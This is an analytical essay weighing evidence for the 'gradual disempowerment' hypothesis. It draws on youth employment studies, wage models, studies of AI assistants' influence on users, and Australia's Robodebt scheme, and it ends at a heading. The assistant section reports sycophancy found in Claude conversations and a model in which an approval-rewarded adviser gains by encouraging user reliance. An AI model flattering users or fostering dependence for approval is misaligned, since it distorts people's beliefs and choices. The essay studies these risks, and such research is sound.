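If AI is starting to make workers dispensable, the first signs should appear among people looking for their first office job, because employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone and beginners tend to do the standard written work that language models do well. Economists have looked for such signs in payrolls, tax records and household surveys. Several have found that young people in exposed jobs are losing ground, but they disagree about how much of this AI has caused. Their dispute matters less for assessing gradual disempowerment than it seems to, because gradual disempowerment and harmless automation both predict that AI will remove some jobs.

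### The gap in American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compares the two most exposed fifths with the rest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the figures every month on its *Canaries dashboard*, which covers about 25,000 firms. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, those firms employed 4.6 million people with a recorded occupation.

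The team's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations has fallen by about 11% since that month, while employment in the others has grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

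Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the paper finds no widespread job loss across the economy. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample in 2022, so even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, the shortfall would be less than 2% of all employment.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI rather than work with it. Young people have lost ground in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, acquired through practice and mentoring.

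### Studies that find less

The Budget Lab at Yale examines whether the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce has shifted. A simple index of such a shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment. If three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of workers to 45%, 30% and 25%, the index is 5%, the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An analysis by the same researchers, dated 14 October 2026, still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

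Yale's result is compatible with Stanford's. If all the missing young workers had moved into other occupations, the index would change by less than two percentage points, and hiring older people in place of beginners wouldn't change it.

Danish data that record who uses AI are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI caused the gap. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed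 occupations as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cause it.

The French study *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, similarly reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It finds no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

Findings on American graduates depend on what researchers count. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared summer 2026 with earlier summers because unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. Graduate unemployment did not spike in summer 2026, even when they included graduates who wanted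 a job but were not actively looking.

But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find new jobs. Such a gradual rise need not produce a spike in one summer. Unemployment figures also leave out people who settle for worse work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates with the most exposed degrees were initially five percentage points less likely to be employed and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

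### Why the studies disagree

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply from March 2022 to July 2023, and ChatGPT was released in the middle of that period. Technology companies had hired heavily while interest rates were low and then stopped. A hiring slowdown, whatever its cause, shrinks the youngest age group of workers most, because workers age out of it every year and fewer new hires replace them.

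Suppose a company employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, and the company hires 25 new people aged 22. If it cuts hiring by a fifth, to 20 a year, the group shrinks to 95 after one year and to 80 after four, a 20% fall with no dismissals. The number of older workers barely changes. Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

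Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In the November 2025 version, they reported a 16% relative decline after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Newer estimates that allow for these shocks also show declines, but depend more on the details of the method. With the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab considers the earlier declines probably unrelated to AI.

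Exposure scores are also a problem because they measure what AI could do in an occupation, while the Danish survey asked what people did with it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in AI use between occupations, and that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use it. If exposed jobs are also easier to do from home or more dependent on degrees, an exposure score can pick up the effects of remote work or education. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work, though the Stanford gap remains when remote work is controlled for.

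The Danish result does not rule out AI as a cause either. The data stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents were common in offices. Employers may also stop training beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It would reduce hiring at firms with and without chatbots, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

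The decline in hiring of young people into exposed occupations looks real, since researchers have found it in three countries. AI probably caused part of the American gap since 2024, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### What a perfect estimate would leave open

Proof that AI caused the whole 19% gap would show that AI can replace some beginners, but ordinary automation has done that before.

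Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American telephone network. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that switched at different times in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Most of the operator jobs disappeared, but later groups of young women were just as likely to have work, because clerical and service jobs grew. Women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work ten years later. An economist with complete payroll data from 1930 would have seen an exposed occupation collapse, but could not have told from the data whether the economy would still need young women's work in 1940.

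When two hypotheses predict the same data, measuring those data better doesn't help decide between them. Suppose a fully proven 19% gap has a probability of 0.5 under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and 0.4 under its rival, which also allows for mass job losses in particular occupations. Someone who gave gradual disempowerment a probability of 0.30 would raise it to about 0.35 on seeing that gap. Economists would need years to turn the disputed estimate into a perfect one, and doing so would barely help settle whether gradual disempowerment is happening.

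### Wages that rise before they collapse

Rising wages are ambiguous evidence too, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simple model of automation, wages climb before they collapse. The paper's first figure plots this path, but its caption gives no dates.

An invented factory shows how this can happen. Making one car takes 100 different tasks. The factory has 1,000 workers, who can each do one task a day, and enough machines to do 9,000 tasks a day.

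- If only people can do any of the tasks, the factory makes 10 cars a day.
- If machines can do 80 of the tasks, each car needs just 20 from people, so the same workers make 50 cars a day. The machines do 4,000 tasks and have plenty of spare capacity. Workers are scarce, and their pay could rise almost fivefold.
- If machines can do 95 of the tasks, the 1,000 workers could support 200 cars a day, but that would need 19,000 machine tasks. Machines are now scarce, and the factory has more people than it needs for the last five tasks. The others can only compete for work that machines also do, so pay falls towards the cost of using a machine.

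Output doesn't fall in the last stage, when the spare workers help the machines and the factory makes 100 cars a day. If the owners bought machines faster, people would stay scarce for longer and the collapse would come later, or not at all if some tasks always needed a person. An economist therefore can't tell from rising wages which stage an economy is in. They could look for signs of a coming collapse, such as pay rises confined to a shrinking set of tasks, but the same signs would appear if new work for people was about to emerge.

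### Good news the hypothesis already allows for

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could prosper despite relative disempowerment. Investment income, government transfers or a basic income could make up for lost pay. Governments might collect more tax and run better services with less petty corruption. People could keep making art, by directing AI systems or by working for smaller audiences.

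Meanwhile, AI systems would make a growing share of economic decisions and control a growing share of resources. Eventually, almost all activity might serve AI operations, such as building ever more computing infrastructure.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people could lose influence even as they prospered, and they did so before the good news arrived, so the claim is not an excuse. But proponents still need other evidence that influence is shrinking.

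The table below compares the two hypotheses on four often-cited observations. The last column lists the additional evidence needed for each observation to distinguish between the hypotheses.

| Observation | Gradual disempowerment | Ordinary technology | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment falls in exposed jobs | Expected, as AI replaces people where it is cheapest to do so | Expected, as some jobs disappear and others grow | Whether the economy still needs those people elsewhere |
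| Average wages rise | Expected for years, followed by a collapse | Expected to continue | Whether pay falls for good while output rises |
| People use AI widely and by choice | Expected, since each user gains even if people together lose influence | Expected, since useful tools spread | Whether people who want to stop can do so |
| Users report high satisfaction | Expected in the relative case | Expected if the tools work | Whether dissatisfied people can still change anything |

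We might give a probability of 0.8 to average wages rising until 2036 under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, and 0.85 under its rival. If wages did keep rising until then, belief in gradual disempowerment would fall from 0.30 to 0.29.

### Measures on which the predictions differ

Better measures would look at what people can still do when they disagree with how a workplace uses AI. One is whether refusing to use AI reduces pay or employment. In the Danish data through 2024, workers who did not use chatbots earned about the same as similar workers who did, and workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use had not lost staff relative to those that did. This is mild evidence against a fast version of the competition mechanism.

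A growing penalty would be hard to interpret, though, because an accountant who refuses to use a spreadsheet also struggles to find work. Measuring how hard it is to return decisions from AI to staff would be more informative. Researchers could randomly choose offices that rely on AI, pay each to return one kind of decision to its staff for three months, and record delays, errors and expense. If they repeated this every two years, the gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts that the difficulty would increase until offices could no longer make the change. Under the ordinary-technology hypothesis, it should stay manageable wherever mistakes matter, because organisations have reasons to preserve their ability to work without AI. Suppose the difficulty did not increase over eight years of heavy AI use, and this result had a probability of 0.25 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 under the second.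 Belief in gradual disempowerment would fall from 0.30 to about 0.13, a much larger change than a decade of rising wages would produce.

Another measure is the share of a productivity gain that goes to workers. If output per worker rises by 10% and pay by 2%, workers have received a fifth of the gain. In the Danish workplaces that gave the most support for chatbots, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Of the chatbot users surveyed, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, and pay did not change. This is consistent with a future in which workers have no claim on the gains, but also with a normal early stage of adoption. The economic historian Robert Allen noted in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, and wages later caught up. A low share for ten years would therefore be weak evidence for gradual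 disempowerment. A share that recovered while AI was doing much of the work would be stronger evidence against it, particularly if workers had won the increase by threatening to leave.

Researchers can directly measure whether workers' threat to strike or quit still works. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage when employers have AI alternatives. The output lost in a strike is a better measure of that leverage than the number of strikes, because workers may stop striking either when they are content or when they know it is hopeless. If half the staff of insurance companies went on strike in 2027 and output fell by 40%, but a similar strike in 2035 cut it by only 5%, insurers would have come to depend much less on their staff. The equivalent measure for quitting is how much more an employer will pay to keep someone who has another offer.

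Ordinary automation also weakens particular unions. When more than 300,000 American telephone workers went on strike in 1947, people with dial telephones could still make local calls because automatic switches had replaced the operators who once connected them. But workers in other industries kept their leverage. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts that workers in most industries will lose leverage at once, and that no new group of workers will gain the power the others have lost.

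Skills matter because people can't take work back if they no longer know how to do it. Researchers can test for skill loss by removing the tool and comparing people's performance with their own earlier results and with that of people who never used it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did something close to this at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Skill loss can also be harmless, since most people have lost some skill at mental arithmetic since calculators arrived, with no visible loss of influence. A test that could distinguish gradual disempowerment from harmless automation would need to measure the skills people use to notice a machine's errors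 and to manage without it.

If employers hire fewer beginners, fewer people will acquire the tacit knowledge that experienced workers get paid for. Workers aged 22 to 25 in 2026 will be 32 to 35 in 2036, when many would normally be supervising others. If the ordinary-technology hypothesis is right, a shortage of experienced staff should push up their pay in the early 2030s and lead employers to train beginners again. If gradual disempowerment is under way, AI should instead take over the supervision before the shortage matters, and junior hiring should stay low. Payroll data showing a recovery in junior hiring in occupations that still used AI heavily would therefore be good evidence against gradual disempowerment.

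### The objection that these measures depend on values

A critic could say that all of this assumes, without saying so, a view of how people ought to live. Someone who is glad never to write another report may feel freer despite having lost a skill. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* brings up the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels where people live very well under the care of vastly superior machines, and asks whether those people are empowered or pets, which no survey or strike record could settle.

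People can agree on a measurement even if they disagree about how much it matters. Whether an office can work for three months without its AI doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks it should. More familiar statistics also involve judgements, such as whether to count research spending as output.

Power also has a formal definition that doesn't require anyone to choose good goals. It averages how well someone could achieve each of many possible goals from where they are. A worker who can keep the AI, modify it or do without it has more power in this sense than one who can only keep it, even if both are happy to keep it. The same post illustrates a gap in this definition with a remote control for the universe whose buttons have no labels. The holder could in principle achieve anything but has no idea how, so measures of power also have to include whether people can predict what their choices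 will do.

This answers only part of the objection, because somebody still has to decide which capacities to measure. Hardly anyone minds depending on electricity, partly because voters and regulators can still change the terms on which companies supply it. Counting every dependence as a loss would favour the gradual disempowerment hypothesis from the start, while counting only what people complained about would favour its rival. Proponents and critics could agree on a list of capacities before collecting any data. They would still disagree about which capacities matter most, so whoever publishes the results should report each one separately instead of combining them into a single score.

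## AI assistants and people's own judgement

People now ask AI assistants about their health, money and marriages, so noticing a machine's errors matters outside work too. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis covers culture as well as the economy, and culture depends on what individuals believe, value and say. If people came to take their beliefs and values from assistants, they could lose influence over culture even if they kept their jobs and votes.

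Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic. The paper's results are more informative about bad advice than about gradual disempowerment. Some smaller studies of how AI changes people's writing are more directly relevant to culture.

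### Two meanings of disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements do not reflect their own values; or
- their actions do not fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could leave this person believing that the forest is scrubland, or press them into ranking economic need above nature when they don't really see it that way. It could also draft a public comment that misstates their position.

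Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. Bad circumstances don't count either, since a prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values is empowered in this sense.

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean something quite different from situational disempowerment. A well-informed citizen whose vote no longer affects anything would be situationally empowered but would have lost the influence that the hypothesis is about. Sharma and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, describing gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive because it narrows the range of actions open to people. They say it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

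The conversations suggest a link between AI assistance and gradual disempowerment. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and assistants will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less, important work could come to reflect human values less while people are still doing it. The conversations can't be used to test this because they don't show whether the teams outcompete people working alone.

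### How common the conversations are

The sample covers 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so these are ratings of potential. A doctor has the same kind of potential over a patient who relies on them for both facts and prescriptions, whether or not the doctor ever misuses it. For beliefs, a mild rating could mean that Claude let a wrong statistic pass, and a severe one that it confirmed a delusion. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

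| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The potential for disempowerment varied widely by subject. It was moderate or severe in 8% to 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

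Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer than signs of the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

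The severe rates are also sensitive to classifier errors. Over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but with only four levels, a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". If Opus wrongly gave 1 in 2,600 harmless conversations a severe rating for beliefs, half of the severe cases would be mistakes. In one known error, the classifier for users who treat Claude as an authority also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates.

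The wording of the question matters too, as Anthropic found when it let outside teams run their own studies on Claude conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations but set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them. Someone who saw only one of these figures could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### The rise over time and the high ratings

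Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues measured change over time using over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

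The rise may still reflect a change in who gives feedback. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 contain ordinary mistakes and 30 have worrying potential. If a better model avoids the mistakes in 400 of those conversations, and users then don't rate them, the same 30 rise from 3% to 5% of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and one year is too short to establish a trend.

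Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but this finding is partly circular because regret is one of the signs used to identify those cases. Ratings stayed high when users had adopted a false belief. High ratings are consistent with both hypotheses, as user satisfaction generally is.

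They would matter more if they shaped later models. Companies train assistants partly with preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts and had a preference model pick the best ones. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much, which is mild evidence against the idea that commercial training pushes strongly towards dependence, although the prompts were artificial.

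### Compared with whose advice?

Friends also hear only one side of a quarrel, and they often take it. Someone with a headache can search their symptoms online and become convinced they have a brain tumour. Nobody has run the same classifiers on messages between friends or on recordings of therapy sessions, so we don't know whether 1 in 1,300 is better or worse than the rate for the advice people would otherwise get. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) says that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked instead, or whether Claude changed their minds. Some users came to Claude because they couldn't afford a professional.

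There is another problem with treating these conversations as evidence of cultural disempowerment. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophancy, agreeing too readily with what the user already thought. That can be very bad for the user. But in those cases the user's view shapes the AI's answer more than the reverse, whereas the hypothesis is that people lose influence over what gets said.

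Developers can also reduce sycophancy. Anthropic found it in 25% of relationship conversations in spring 2026, then trained its next model on similar situations. In a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, the new model was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance.

### An index for advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds the missing comparison into a definition:

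disempowerment = value attainable alone − expected value with the adviser

"Value attainable alone" is the best the person could have done from their starting position without an adviser. "Expected value with the adviser" is what they can expect on average from some later time onwards, given their position and how often they follow the advice by then. Both values are measured against the person's original goals. Subtracting the second from the first gives the person's loss, which is negative if the adviser has helped.

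In Oberman's simplest case, a person chooses every day between a hard task they care about, worth 1, and an easy one worth 0. Without the adviser, they always choose the hard task and get 1 a day. The adviser can send messages that encourage reliance. Each message closes a tenth of the gap between the person's current reliance and complete reliance, so after two messages the person follows the advice on 19% of days (0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90).

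If the adviser always recommends the easy task, the person now gets 0.81 a day on average, and the index is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If it always recommends the hard task, they still get 1 and the index is 0. But even then, they are guaranteed only 0.81 whatever the adviser recommends. Oberman tracks this guaranteed value separately. It is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because it falls even while the person is doing well.

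The index leaves out changes in what people want, so it can't measure distorted value judgements. It also holds people's abilities fixed at their starting level. If this person's skills faded until they managed the hard task on only 90% of the days they acted alone, they would get about 0.73 (0.81 × 0.9). The true loss would be 0.27, but the model's estimate would still be 0.19.

Oberman also works out when an adviser that is rewarded for approval would gain by encouraging reliance. Encouraging reliance lowers approval a little now and raises it more later, so the adviser gains only if the relationship lasts. With one set of numbers, the best strategy never encourages reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. The exact switch is an artefact of those numbers, but the result suggests checking whether people come to rely more on assistants that remember earlier conversations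 than on ones that start afresh.

### Experiments on reliance

Randomized experiments can measure how well people perform alone, for comparison with how well they perform with AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems. They gave some people access to GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. Those people solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for people who never had GPT-5.

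That gap is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who could not solve basic problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. When they repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints is safe.

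These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and a drop right after losing a tool may not persist. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) says most research on reliance has the same limitation, because it measures people immediately after they use AI and so can't show what happens to their judgement over months.

Longer trials have found less of an effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. People who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used a neutral AI, but they spent no less time with others and were no less humble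 about their own opinions. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of people who tried three styles of AI preferred the sycophantic one.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which the kind of chatbot use that researchers assigned had no significant effect on people's outcomes. Those who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been struggling already. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a five-week experiment in which people assigned to use AI for social and emotional purposes grew more attached to it but reported no greater dependence. These results count slightly against a fast loss of independence but provide almost no evidence about a slow one.

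### Whether expression is narrowing

If AI pulls everyone's writing in the same direction, people are losing some influence over what they say. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a language model. Heavy users of the model were nearly 70% more likely to end up neutral, and they more often said the essay wasn't in their own voice. But people chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have been most willing to let it write.

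Another part of the work avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had models from three companies revise them using the same expert feedback the students received. The students made small revisions that went in different directions, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction. The models changed the meaning even when asked to fix only the grammar.

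This is probably the best evidence here for the cultural part of the hypothesis, because the models changed what the essays said without the writers asking them to. It doesn't show how many writers would have accepted the changes.

People's wording can become more alike without their ideas doing the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined code submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. The code became more alike in its literal text, but the study found no such convergence in how contestants approached the problems. Programmers adopted AI early and heavily, so this counts against the idea that using the same tools quickly makes people think alike. The result may not extend to most writing, though, because contests reward people for finding a better approach than everyone else and most writing doesn't.

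### What ten years of data would have to show

A fall in the rate of bad advice would be the easiest good result to get and one of the least informative. Companies have reasons to train sycophancy out of their products, and gradual disempowerment could happen even with accurate, pleasant assistants. If we give such a fall a probability of 0.7 under the hypothesis and 0.8 under its rival, seeing it would lower the probability of the hypothesis only from 0.30 to about 0.27.

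A better test would follow the same people from 2027 to 2036 as they brought more of their decisions to AI. Researchers would keep the classifier and its wording fixed, and also apply it to advice from friends and professionals. Every year they would randomly choose some participants to go without AI for a month, then measure how well those people reasoned, whether they rejected bad advice planted by the researchers, and how much their opinions and arguments varied. They should also say beforehand how large a decline would count, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends.

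Gradual disempowerment would be less likely if the heaviest users of AI assistants still rejected planted bad advice about as often in 2036 as in 2027, and their unaided essays remained as varied as those of people who rarely used AI. If this result has a probability of 0.25 under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and 0.6 under its rival, observing it would lower the probability of gradual disempowerment from 0.30 to about 0.15. Learning only that the result had not occurred would raise that probability from 0.30 to about 0.45, and a clear decline on both measures should raise it further.

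People's judgement could stay sound but no longer affect the culture around them, so researchers would also need to watch what happens when audiences turn against something AI makes. Kulveit and colleagues want to track how much popular content comes mainly from AI, but people could still have influence when that share is high if audiences could lower it. If AI made most popular music by 2036, but listeners who grew tired of it could still shift the charts back to human musicians within a year or two, the cultural part of the hypothesis would be hard to defend.

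## Government decision systems that were switched off

Someone whose income depends on a government decision system can't switch to another provider. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis therefore relies heavily on the delegation ratchet, the claim that decisions handed to machines become ever harder to take back. Sahoo's model contains an extreme version, in which an institution never regains the capacity it loses. If delegation only moved in one direction, governments should almost never take decisions back.

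Governments have switched off decision systems dozens of times, most famously in Australia. But most of these systems were fairly simple software doing work that the government could stop or return to staff, so these cases are weaker evidence against the ratchet than one would expect from their number.

### How Robodebt produced debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as "Robodebt" from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The department also had tax records, which usually gave a yearly total. Its software spread that total evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with each report. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, and anyone who couldn't received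 a debt. Some of the claims went back to 2010.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then lost his job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits from January to June. The software spreads his A$26,000 for the tax year evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives him earnings of A$1,000 in each, including the 13 he spent on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified rule), he appears to have been overpaid A$425 each time. The department would claim 13 × A$425 = A$5,525 from him, though he owes nothing.

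Averaging works for people with steady earnings. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out, in a Conversation article about his report for the later public inquiry, that many people on benefits don't have steady earnings, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The department claimed A$2,754 from one woman, Deanna Amato, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*. A recalculation put her real debt at A$1.48. In all, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, in some cases by taking tax refunds or money from bank accounts.

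### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. A paper for ministers in February 2015 said parliament would need to change the law. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March didn't mention averaging and said the new approach would not change how officials assessed income, and the committee approved it.

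By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017, then resumed it after the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015. The commission found no corrupt conduct by four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

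Meanwhile, a tribunal that heard benefits appeals repeatedly rejected averaging. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, so the department could comply and keep using averaging in other cases. Other people in the same position were unlikely to hear about the ruling. The public inquiry later recommended a system for publishing significant first-level rulings.

The government ended the scheme once it faced a case that could produce a ruling that applied to everyone. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, warned that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November, Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, filed its arguments in Amato's case. A week later the government said it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. It then conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful, and on 27 November the court made orders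 that both sides had agreed to, as Victoria Legal Aid's *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019) reported.

The department took about five years to act on the advice of its colleagues' lawyers. People caused nearly all of this delay. No official seems to have argued that the department couldn't manage without the software, which is the reason for delay we would expect from the ratchet.

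### What the government paid back

A class action on behalf of everyone affected began on the day the government dropped averaging. In the first settlement, in June 2021, the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of cancelling the debts and refunding what it had collected, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge called the scheme a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or officials had actually known it was unlawful.

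The evidence emerged after an election brought in a new government, which took office in May 2022 and set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. In July 2023 the commission reported that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", a phrase Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One asked the government to consider a legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms and a clear route to appeal. Another asked it to consider a body with the power to audit such systems.

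The inquiry also made thousands of documents public, and two members of the class action used them to challenge the 2021 settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which means roughly that officials harmed people by acting unlawfully and either knew it was unlawful or didn't care. The government settled again, and the court approved the new terms on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payments.

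About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the case, they will receive an average of about A$3,500 each. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The court expected all the fixed payments to be made by February 2027, but individual assessments could take until July 2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported plans to exempt the money from tax and income tests, and parliament passed the bill in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The funder is still contesting its share, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

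SBS News puts the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion, but that figure seems to include debts that the government cancelled without collecting. Refunds and settlements come to about A$1.41 billion (751 + 112 + 548.5 million). The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Five other reversals

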